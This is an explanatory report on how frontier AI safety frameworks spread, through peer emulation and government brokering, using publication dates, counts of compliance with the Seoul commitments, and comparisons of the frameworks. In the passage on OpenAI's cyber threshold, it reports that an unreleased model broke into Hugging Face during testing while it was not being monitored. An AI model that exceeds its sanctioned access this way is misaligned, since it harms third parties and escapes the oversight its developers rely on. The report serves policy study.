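# How frontier AI safety frameworks spread: copying between rivals and brokering by governments

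## What a frontier safety framework is and the two explanations for its spread

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" models are those at or near the highest capability of the day. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses the name Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and at least twelve companies had one by late 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number had more than doubled within that year.

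No law required the early companies to write these documents, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its own a "voluntary framework". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements, but most remain voluntary. There are two main explanations for why a dozen companies adopted the same voluntary practice within about two years. One is that they copied a rival, and the other is that governments asked them to and set a deadline.

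### What a framework contains

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides a typical framework into four parts. The company identifies how its models could cause a catastrophe. It then describes how it will gather evidence about what a model can do, which safeguards it considers adequate at each level of ability, and how it will hold itself to these commitments. Alaga and colleagues define a catastrophe as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. No common standard exists for how much risk is acceptable, so each company sets its own.

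Most frameworks cover three risks: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists all three. It was published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped invent the format. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, and xAI adds loss of control. Cohere writes about malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are existing harms rather than possible future catastrophes.

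Within a domain, the company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability and has two levels, both quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. "High" means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In biology, for instance, it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model. "Critical" means that a model creates a new kind of route to harm with no ready precedent, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel agent. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

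METR counted nine recurring elements across the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights (protection against theft) | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
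| Stated timing of tests | 9 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the document | 12 |

Three of the twelve adopters, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, have frameworks without capability thresholds. Thresholds are the central mechanism of a framework because they make its safeguards depend on test results. This matters for any account of the spread, since these three companies adopted only the general idea of a published risk policy.

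The conditions for halting have also moved over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes the promise depend on competitors. Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

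- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong argument of that kind. It will delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

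Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The people who make these decisions mostly work for the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, have the final say, but the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with limited external accountability.

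### One threshold, from test result to safeguard

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, includes a threshold called "CBRN uplift level 1", which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose Google has trained a new model and wants to release it.

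1. Before the first release outside the company, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which are tests of specific threat scenarios. Testers give the model extra tools and computing time where appropriate, since outsiders would probably do the same.
2. Google compares the results with an alert threshold. This sits below the real one as a buffer, and its job is to flag a model that might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment.
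3. If the model trips the alert, Google's experts, with outside help if they need it, work out how close it is to level 1 and prepare a response plan. If they find that the model is still a long way off and the risk acceptable, the plan may be no more than a new alert threshold.
4. If the model has reached level 1, Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied them could strip out the safeguards. The baseline is the second level in a scheme from RAND, a research institute, and Google adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, for example background checks and round-the-clock incident response. It goes no higher because the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be very capable thieves.
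5. Google also builds safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and verifying users, and then tries to break them. It writes up the remaining risk together with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.
6. The governance function reviews all this. Google releases the model only if the reviewers accept the remaining risk.

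The procedure is flexible. Google may accept less security if that matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. When assessing risk, it may take into account that another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. For misuse risks, the review in step 6 governs only external release, so Google can keep training the model and using it in-house.

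OpenAI recently had to apply one of its own thresholds. Its announcement of 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), said that internal tests and expert assessments meant it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. From that day it ran a new monitoring system whenever Astra used tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that this took roughly 20% more computing, and that OpenAI had also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. So crossing a threshold can place a burden on a company. But how well such a framework protects depends on how well the developer measures its models' capabilities. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and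 OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

### Emulation, brokering and two other causes

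Governments became involved through international AI summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. In the Seoul commitments, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit, and four more joined them later.

**Peer emulation** means that a developer adopts a framework because a rival has one. It may want to match the rival's reputation, learn from the rival's work, or avoid losing staff and customers who care about safety. To count as emulation, the developer must have been unlikely to write a framework without the rival's example, or likely to write one only much later. Anthropic's own rules apply the same mechanism to single safeguards rather than whole frameworks. If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort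 to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

**Government brokering** means that a government gets developers to adopt a framework without passing a law. It asks them to, brings them together, drafts terms they can all sign and sets a deadline. If this explanation is right, a developer would have published nothing, or published much later, without the government's request and deadline.

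Frameworks can also resemble each other because companies drew on a common source. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the UK government published guidance that set out seven practices for such policies. Two companies that worked from the same outline would produce similar documents even if neither had read the other's, so a resemblance between frameworks is weak evidence of copying. Government guidance acts as a common source when a company uses it for its own reasons, and as brokering when the company publishes because ministers asked it to.

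The other is law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit both, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The company's own description of the new document makes the legal motive plain. The effect of expecting a law is much harder to isolate. Alaga and colleagues wrote in 2024 that regulation might one day require frameworks. A company that agreed had reason to start early, whatever its rivals did, and to say yes when a government asked, since refusing might have made a law more likely. Some of what looks like brokering may therefore be companies anticipating a law.

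In practice the two causes occur together. In a single footnote on the wider discussion that informed its framework, Google cites the UK government's guidance, METR's collection of frameworks, Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, Anthropic's compliance document for the California law, and technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The footnote shows what Google was reading by April 2026, but not why the company first wrote a framework two years earlier.

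### Why the answer matters

Partial adoption may be worth much less than it appears. Google states that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them, and Anthropic makes a similar argument about pauses. So it matters what would lead developers without a framework to adopt one, and what would keep existing frameworks from weakening.

If rivals copy one another unprompted, voluntary leadership may be enough to spread frameworks. One company sets an example, outsiders compare the results, and no company wants to rank last. Alaga and colleagues proposed grading frameworks from A to F partly to encourage such a "race to the top", and Anthropic lists setting an example among the ways it hopes to advance its recommendations for the industry. Supporters of this view can point out that Anthropic moved first, without a legal duty, and that OpenAI and Google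 DeepMind both had frameworks before the Seoul commitments existed. On this reading, governments endorsed a practice that companies had already worked out and that would have kept spreading without government involvement. However, Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement in Seoul, so it may have been preparing for the summit.

Emulation is also a problematic basis for policy because companies can copy weaker commitments as well as stronger ones. Google's framework allows it to consider rivals' weaker safeguards when it sets its own, and Anthropic has made its promises to delay depend on what competitors do. If reputation and competition drive adoption, a leader that loosens its framework could prompt the others to do the same.

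If companies needed a government request and a deadline to adopt frameworks, the spread may stall when summit hosts and ministers change and governments lose interest. A company that published to meet a deadline has little reason to revise its framework afterwards, and a newcomer that nobody asks has little reason to write one. Governments would then have to keep asking, or require frameworks by law. Supporters of this view can point out that four companies had frameworks in September 2024 and that the count more than doubled in the year of the Paris deadline. Some later adopters, such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, also seem remote from the competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so rivalry with those three explains their adoption less well. But companies chose whether to sign at Seoul, and those that already meant to write a framework had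 the least to lose by signing. If they made up most of the signatories, publications would have clustered around the deadline even if it had little effect.

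## Who published a framework and when

Five of the twelve companies published a framework in the seventeen months between September 2023 and the start of February 2025. The other seven published theirs by the end of March 2025, most of them within days of the Paris summit.

### The dates of the twelve frameworks

OpenAI (2023) dated its Preparedness Framework, then labelled a beta version, 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind dated its own 17 May 2024. For others, the evidence gives only a month. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's first policy under September 2023. Alaga and colleagues give July 2024 for Magic, a Californian company that wants to build human-level AI by automating coding and research. Meta announced its framework in February 2025 in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), a post that links the framework to the promise made in Seoul.

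Four more companies included a date in the web addresses of their frameworks, which the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists. Cohere's contains "february-2025" and xAI's contains "2025.02.20". Amazon's ends in "final-2-9", which probably means the text was final on 9 February. G42's contains a string of digits that gives 6 February 2025 if it is a standard computer timestamp.

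The publication dates of Naver's and Microsoft's frameworks are the hardest to determine. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of companies that have published frameworks, seems to be in order of publication, since the dates above all fit that order. Naver appears between Magic and Meta, and Microsoft between Cohere and Amazon.

The table shows each date relative to the opening day of the nearest summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives those days as 1 November 2023 for Bletchley, 21 May 2024 for Seoul and 10 February 2025 for Paris. A range means that the evidence establishes only the month or the order of events.

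| Developer | First published | Signed the Seoul commitments | Distance from the nearest summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 32 to 61 days before Bletchley |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 47 days after Bletchley |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 4 days before Seoul |
| Magic | July 2024 | 7 February 2025 | 41 to 71 days after Seoul |
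| Naver | Between July 2024 and early February 2025 | 21 May 2024 | Between Seoul and Paris |
| Meta | Early February 2025 | 21 May 2024 | 4 to 9 days before Paris |
| G42 | Probably 6 February 2025 | 21 May 2024 | 4 days before Paris |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 21 May 2024 | From 4 days before Paris to 10 days after |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 21 May 2024 | From 4 days before Paris to 10 days after |
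| Amazon | 9 February 2025 or soon after | 21 May 2024 | From 1 day before Paris to 10 days after |
| xAI | 20 February 2025 (draft) | 21 May 2024 | 10 days after Paris |
| NVIDIA | By the end of March 2025 | 7 February 2025 | At most 49 days after Paris |

The signing dates are more certain. The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the sixteen original signatories, ten of which are in the table. The government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them that day as NVIDIA, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. The government updated its page on that date, so the four may have agreed somewhat earlier.

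### Dates that depend on a judgement

Two METR documents differ on whether NVIDIA had published a framework. An older copy of *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven frameworks, including xAI's draft, and puts NVIDIA among the signatories without one. The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts NVIDIA as the twelfth company with a framework. The simplest explanation is that the older copy predates the March edition and NVIDIA published in the weeks between, though METR may also have been slow to notice the framework.

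NVIDIA has since revised its framework. The current version, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), applies from August 2025, so using that date would put NVIDIA's adoption about five months too late. NVIDIA is also an unusual adopter because it has a framework for frontier models but, according to Simkin and colleagues, has none in development. They define a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence.

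Magic published its framework at least 191 days before it joined the commitments, so signing them cannot have prompted the framework. Its later signing also explains why two counts from the late summer of 2024 differ. METR's August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered the original signatories and found three with detailed policies. In September, Alaga and colleagues looked at all developers and found four, including Magic.

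**Google DeepMind** published its framework before the Seoul summit. The August 2024 METR edition lists it among the three that existed before the commitments, and the UK press release allowed for such cases by asking companies to publish "where they have not done so already". But the company may already have been preparing for the summit. A study of how companies behaved after signing should therefore count it as an early adopter, while a study of how summits affect publication should count its framework as a Seoul release.

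**xAI** first published a draft and later replaced it. One copy of the draft has the date 20 February 2025 in its web address, but the draft could have been online earlier. By December 2025, METR no longer listed the document as a draft.

It is harder to say whether xAI's draft counts as a framework than when it appeared. OpenAI's first version was also provisional, and everyone dates OpenAI's adoption from it. But that version set binding rules under which OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or below. xAI's draft described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. METR found no conditions for halting deployment in the draft but did find them in the later text, although that text still describes procedures that xAI "may utilize". The table uses the draft's date because METR counted xAI from then on. A stricter standard would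 put xAI's adoption somewhere between March and December 2025.

### How closely the dates bunch around the summits

Only Google DeepMind published its framework within two weeks of the Seoul summit. Six companies (Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) published theirs within two weeks of the Paris summit, and NVIDIA may have been a seventh. No company published within two weeks of the Bletchley summit. Anthropic published at least a month before it, and OpenAI almost seven weeks after.

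Companies published six of the twelve frameworks in the four weeks around the Paris summit, which make up about 3.5% of the time between September 2023 and December 2025. If they had published at random times, fewer than one framework would have fallen in those weeks on average.

The bunching is even clearer among the companies that had signed in May 2024 and still owed a framework. At most one of them, Naver, published in the first eight months after Seoul. The other six that eventually published all waited until February 2025. Most companies treated the deadline as the time to publish, though we can't tell from the dates alone how many would have published later without one.

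METR recorded no new adopters between March and December 2025. The December edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the same twelve companies as the March edition, so the doubling that Bengio and colleagues reported for 2025 came entirely in the first three months.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Magic published after it without having signed the summit's commitments. Published accounts commonly overlook this timing. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) introduces all twelve frameworks as having followed the summit.

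### How many signatories kept the promise

Of the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. That leaves thirteen that promised something they did not yet have. Seven of the thirteen had published by December 2025:

- Amazon
- Cohere
- G42
- Meta
- Microsoft
- Naver
- xAI

The completion rate is therefore 54%. If xAI's draft counts, all seven documents were out by 20 February 2025, ten days after the Paris summit opened, and the rate had not risen by December.

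The six others were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung did publish documents, but METR counts neither. It describes IBM's as a summary of the company's existing governance practices and Samsung's as a safety framework for on-device AI. The signed text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), calls for "a safety framework focused on severe risks", which supports METR's decision on IBM. The decision on Samsung is more debatable, since the company calls its document a safety framework.

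The rate changes with the rule for counting:

| Rule | Published | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's list, original signatories without a framework when they signed | 7 of 13 | 54% |
| The same, with IBM's and Samsung's documents accepted | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| The same thirteen, but only frameworks with capability thresholds | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| The same thirteen plus Google DeepMind, treated as a Seoul release | 8 of 14 | 57% |
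| All twenty signatories, less the four that already had a framework | 8 of 16 | 50% |

The 38% leaves out Naver and Cohere, whose frameworks have no capability thresholds. The last row adds NVIDIA, which published a framework, and MiniMax and 01.AI, which had not published one by December 2025. This row is a little unfair to those three because they joined only three days before the deadline, though NVIDIA still published within weeks.

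Under most of these rules, about half of the companies that were due to produce a framework did so. That rate is fairly high for a promise with no legal penalty, but far below the full compliance that the Seoul announcement implied. Simply counting twelve frameworks among twenty signatories (60%) makes the commitments look more effective than they were, because four of the twelve companies already had a framework when they signed.

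### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, checked the sixteen original signatories at the deadline and published its results as the Seoul Commitment Tracker. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

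According to ITU's fuller breakdown of the same tracker, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. This matches the announcement, which counted the last two groups together as ten.

By March 2025, METR had listed frameworks from ten of those same sixteen companies, whereas The Midas Project counted six that met the commitments in full. The counts differ mainly because METR asked whether a company had published a framework, while The Midas Project asked whether it had done everything it promised, including defining intolerable risks and explaining how it would keep models below them. METR warns readers that listing a document does not endorse its substance.

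Meta and xAI both appear on METR's list but fell short in the tracker. METR's March 2025 analysis suggests possible reasons. It found no conditions for halting deployment in xAI's draft, and it did not include Meta among the companies that stated when and how often they would run their tests.

The four partial cases and the six full ones also add up to ten, the number of original signatories on METR's list. The tracker probably counts companies with an incomplete framework as "partial" and companies with none as failures. If so, the two sources match on which companies published and differ only in how much credit they give a weak document.

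Neither count settles that last point. The Midas Project's grades depend on how one group reads loosely worded promises. But other reviewers have also been severe. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores from 8% to 34%. METR's count is better for measuring the spread of frameworks because it depends less on the reviewer's standards, while the Midas Project's tracker is a better guide to whether companies kept their word.

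### The list since 2025

Most of the known activity since the Paris deadline has been companies revising frameworks they already had. In December 2025, METR's list included updates for four of the twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It omitted NVIDIA's August 2025 revision, so it may have omitted other small changes too. Still, companies that published around the Paris deadline appear to have revised their frameworks less than the early adopters did.

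Anthropic has revised its framework most often. It published the first version in September 2023, version 2.0 in October 2024, and two smaller updates in March and May 2025. It released version 3.0 in February 2026, and METR lists four updates since then, up to version 3.4. Google DeepMind had reached version 2.0 by March 2025, version 3.0 by December 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI replaced its beta with a second version in 2025 and is now rewriting that version.

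The figure of twelve dates from December 2025, so it leaves out any company that published its first framework in 2026. Newcomers will also be harder to interpret than the companies that published for the Paris summit. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, and that the European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to give the EU AI Office a framework. A large developer that publishes for the first time in California may only be obeying the law. A company that gives its framework only to the EU AI Office would not appear on any public list.

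## Copying between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete for the same customers and researchers, and all three published frameworks before promising any government that they would. If developers copy their rivals voluntarily, these three are the most likely to have done so. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had Anthropic's policy in mind when it wrote its own. The evidence for Google DeepMind is weaker.

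### What Anthropic hoped its rivals would do

When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped to give "useful inspiration" to other companies facing similar decisions. At the Bletchley summit on 1 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries would build on each other's ideas (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*).

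The phrase "race to the top" inverts "race to the bottom". Competition can weaken safety because a company that skips tests can release its model sooner. Anthropic hoped that a public framework would make competition strengthen safety instead, presumably because a company without one would look careless beside a company that had one.

Amodei spent 10–20% of his time on Anthropic's policy for three months and wrote several drafts from scratch, and a co-founder spent half their time on it over the same period. He suggested that anyone writing a similar policy treat safeguards as product requirements, so that a missed safety deadline would hold up training or a launch. He didn't want governments to turn Anthropic's text into law, but hoped they would take the best parts of each company's version.

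When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it made being "exportable" a design principle and hoped other companies would use the policy as a prototype.

When Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it concluded that the policy had encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards. It pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. It added that some companies had built classifiers like its own, which screen requests and answers for help with biological weapons.

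This verdict calls for caution because Anthropic has an obvious interest in having led the industry, and its evidence is mostly the order of events. "A few months" also fits OpenAI much better than Google DeepMind. OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, while Google DeepMind took 241 days, or almost eight months. Still, Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds had mostly failed to build the consensus about AI risks that it had hoped for among companies and governments.

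### How OpenAI came to write its framework

On 26 October 2023, 37 days after Anthropic's policy took effect, OpenAI announced that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. The announcement was in an update for the Bletchley summit, after the UK government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. So the short gap could reflect Anthropic's example, the government's request, or both.

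A note in the update is the clearest sign that OpenAI was thinking about policies like Anthropic's. OpenAI (2023) explained that it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's capabilities can jump without a significant increase in scale, such as through better algorithms. OpenAI had little reason to explain this unless it expected readers to compare its policy with those that used the name. The explanation is less convincing, since the first version of Anthropic's policy already defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements, so the two companies differed more over the label than over what their policies covered.

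However, Anthropic credited the idea behind the label to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, and said that government proposals in the UK, EU and US had also shaped its commitments. So OpenAI could have been responding to that wider discussion.

In the December text, OpenAI credited "other organizations" for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, without naming Anthropic, and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. In the same passage, it described the framework as one more way to meet the voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023. It did not say that either its rivals' policies or these commitments were the reason for the framework.

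OpenAI had also been doing some of this work before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of models above a certain capability. The board's first case was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI noted that the board had some features often discussed in connection with responsible scaling policies. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI also let the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

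But the board dealt only with release decisions, not with whether to train a model. The Preparedness Framework added published risk levels and a rule for halting development, both of which Anthropic had published in September. OpenAI may well have written some internal policy without Anthropic's example or the summit, but they probably affected when it published and how much it promised.

Amodei's account implies that Anthropic took about three months to draft its policy, and OpenAI's beta framework appeared about three months after that policy was published. This timing would fit OpenAI starting work in response to Anthropic. But OpenAI had already chosen its four risk categories by 26 October, so it may have started before Anthropic published.

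### Google DeepMind and the comparison of the texts

Google DeepMind's case is harder to judge because, when it published its framework in May 2024, two rivals already had frameworks, the UK had hosted one summit, and the next was four days away. The company said that it wanted to identify dangerous capabilities before they arrived, but any developer could give that reason. The sources that Google cites in its 2026 version do not single out a rival as the model for its framework. Anthropic counts Google DeepMind among the companies it influenced, but offers no evidence beyond the frameworks' similarity and timing.

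The three original texts share a basic design. Each company tests for dangerous capabilities as its models grow and ties stronger safeguards to the results. The companies also schedule tests similarly, by "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
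| Main risks | Misuse, especially for weapons; models that replicate on their own | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; AI research |
| Scale | AI Safety Levels for the model as a whole | Four levels, from low to critical, for each risk | Critical capability levels for each risk |
| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
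| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above "medium" risk; no further development above "high" | Hold release or development, or take other steps to stay below the level |

Effective compute is a fairly specific technical idea, so three companies are unlikely to have independently thought of using it to schedule tests. But they could all have taken it from the same outside experts. The different multiples suggest that each company worked out its own numbers.

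OpenAI's document shared this design with Anthropic's but differed in how it defined levels and scored models. Anthropic defined only its current level and the next one in detail, and promised to define each later level before training models that reached the one below. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". OpenAI defined all four of its levels at once, though it called the thresholds speculative. It also scored each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. The first score determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft, and the second determined whether it could release the model.

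The companies also guarded differently against overshooting a threshold. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early, with a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. It tested at every fourfold increase, so a model should not have been able to become dangerous between two tests. OpenAI set no such margin and planned to forecast its models' risks instead.

Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate made decisions by default, and the board could reverse them.

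OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have influenced Anthropic in turn. Anthropic's October 2024 revision replaced levels for whole models with separate thresholds for different capabilities, which the other two companies already had. The new weapons threshold covered help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had set its "high" level at help for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course. In a new footnote, Anthropic also explained that it did not yet understand the risk from persuasion, one of OpenAI's four categories, well enough to make commitments about it.

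None of this proves that Anthropic borrowed from OpenAI. Anthropic said that separate thresholds allowed more targeted safeguards, and it credited outside experts and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. But if companies were learning from one another, the first framework would probably change in response to later ones. Amodei's description at Bletchley also fits mutual learning better than one company leading and several following.

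### How a framework could pass between rivals

Anthropic relied most on reputation to spread frameworks to other companies, and OpenAI's December text offers some evidence that reputation mattered. OpenAI publicly credited the companies that had gone first and called on others to join them, so it evidently thought that having a framework reflected well on a developer. But reputation only works if outsiders notice who lacks a framework. Google DeepMind didn't publish one until almost five months after OpenAI's beta, so the pressure on it cannot have been overwhelming.

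A framework might also help a company recruit. Amodei said that the time he and his co-founder had spent on the policy "sent a meaningful signal to employees" that the leadership took safety seriously. A rival that feared losing safety-minded researchers to Anthropic would have had a reason to send the same signal. This is plausible, but Amodei was describing the effect on Anthropic's own staff and offered no evidence that anyone had left a rival because it lacked a framework.

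People also carried ideas between these companies when they changed jobs, but most of these moves came too early or too late to explain the copying. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders had worked at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021, and so had Christiano before he founded the Alignment Research Center. Jan Leike, whom OpenAI's October 2023 update lists as its head of alignment, moved to Anthropic in May 2024, after both companies had frameworks. These moves suggest that the people involved already shared many ideas, which is another reason similar documents need not be copies.

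Finally, companies that publish later can reuse the structure and definitions of a rival's framework instead of spending months of executive time on their own. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but they do not say which ones or how they know. OpenAI and Google DeepMind borrowed the general design but not the wording, so having a ready-made text probably mattered more to companies that published later.

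### Permission to match a weaker rival

Companies that copy each other's safeguards may also copy the exceptions. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published terms under which it could relax its own safeguards if a rival's were weaker.

Anthropic had originally rejected this idea. In 2023 it accepted that a model might later need fewer safeguards if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count the effect of other companies' models, to avoid a race to the bottom. If rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely.

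The October 2024 version replaced this with a much broader exception, in a footnote. It applied if another developer had reached or was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own contribution to the danger would be small.

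| Date | Developer | When it could use weaker safeguards | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | In an "extreme emergency", for example one caused by a rogue state | Consult governments and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | If another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
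| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | If other developers do not adopt similar protocols | No set procedure; the company stated this as a general caveat |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | If another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI followed Anthropic within about six months, which is consistent with copying. But METR had suggested an exception for this situation when it introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in September 2023, so the companies may have had a common source too. OpenAI made its exception stricter than Anthropic's by promising to remain more protective than the rival.

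All three exceptions rest on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent little harm, and its developer may lose customers by adding them.

Each company can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to another's. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A second relaxes its own in response, and a third then cites both. Each step may seem to add little danger, even though the industry as a whole has become much less safe. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the weaker rival's would slow this process, but it would still allow OpenAI to relax them when the rival did. Anthropic's 2023 footnote is a good statement of the case against the exception the company adopted a year later.

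Another problem, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company that wants to use such an exception has an incentive to argue that its model adds little risk, even when that isn't true. Outsiders would find this claim hard to check, because the company that profits from the release also judges the risk.

### Version 3 and the end of the pledge to pause

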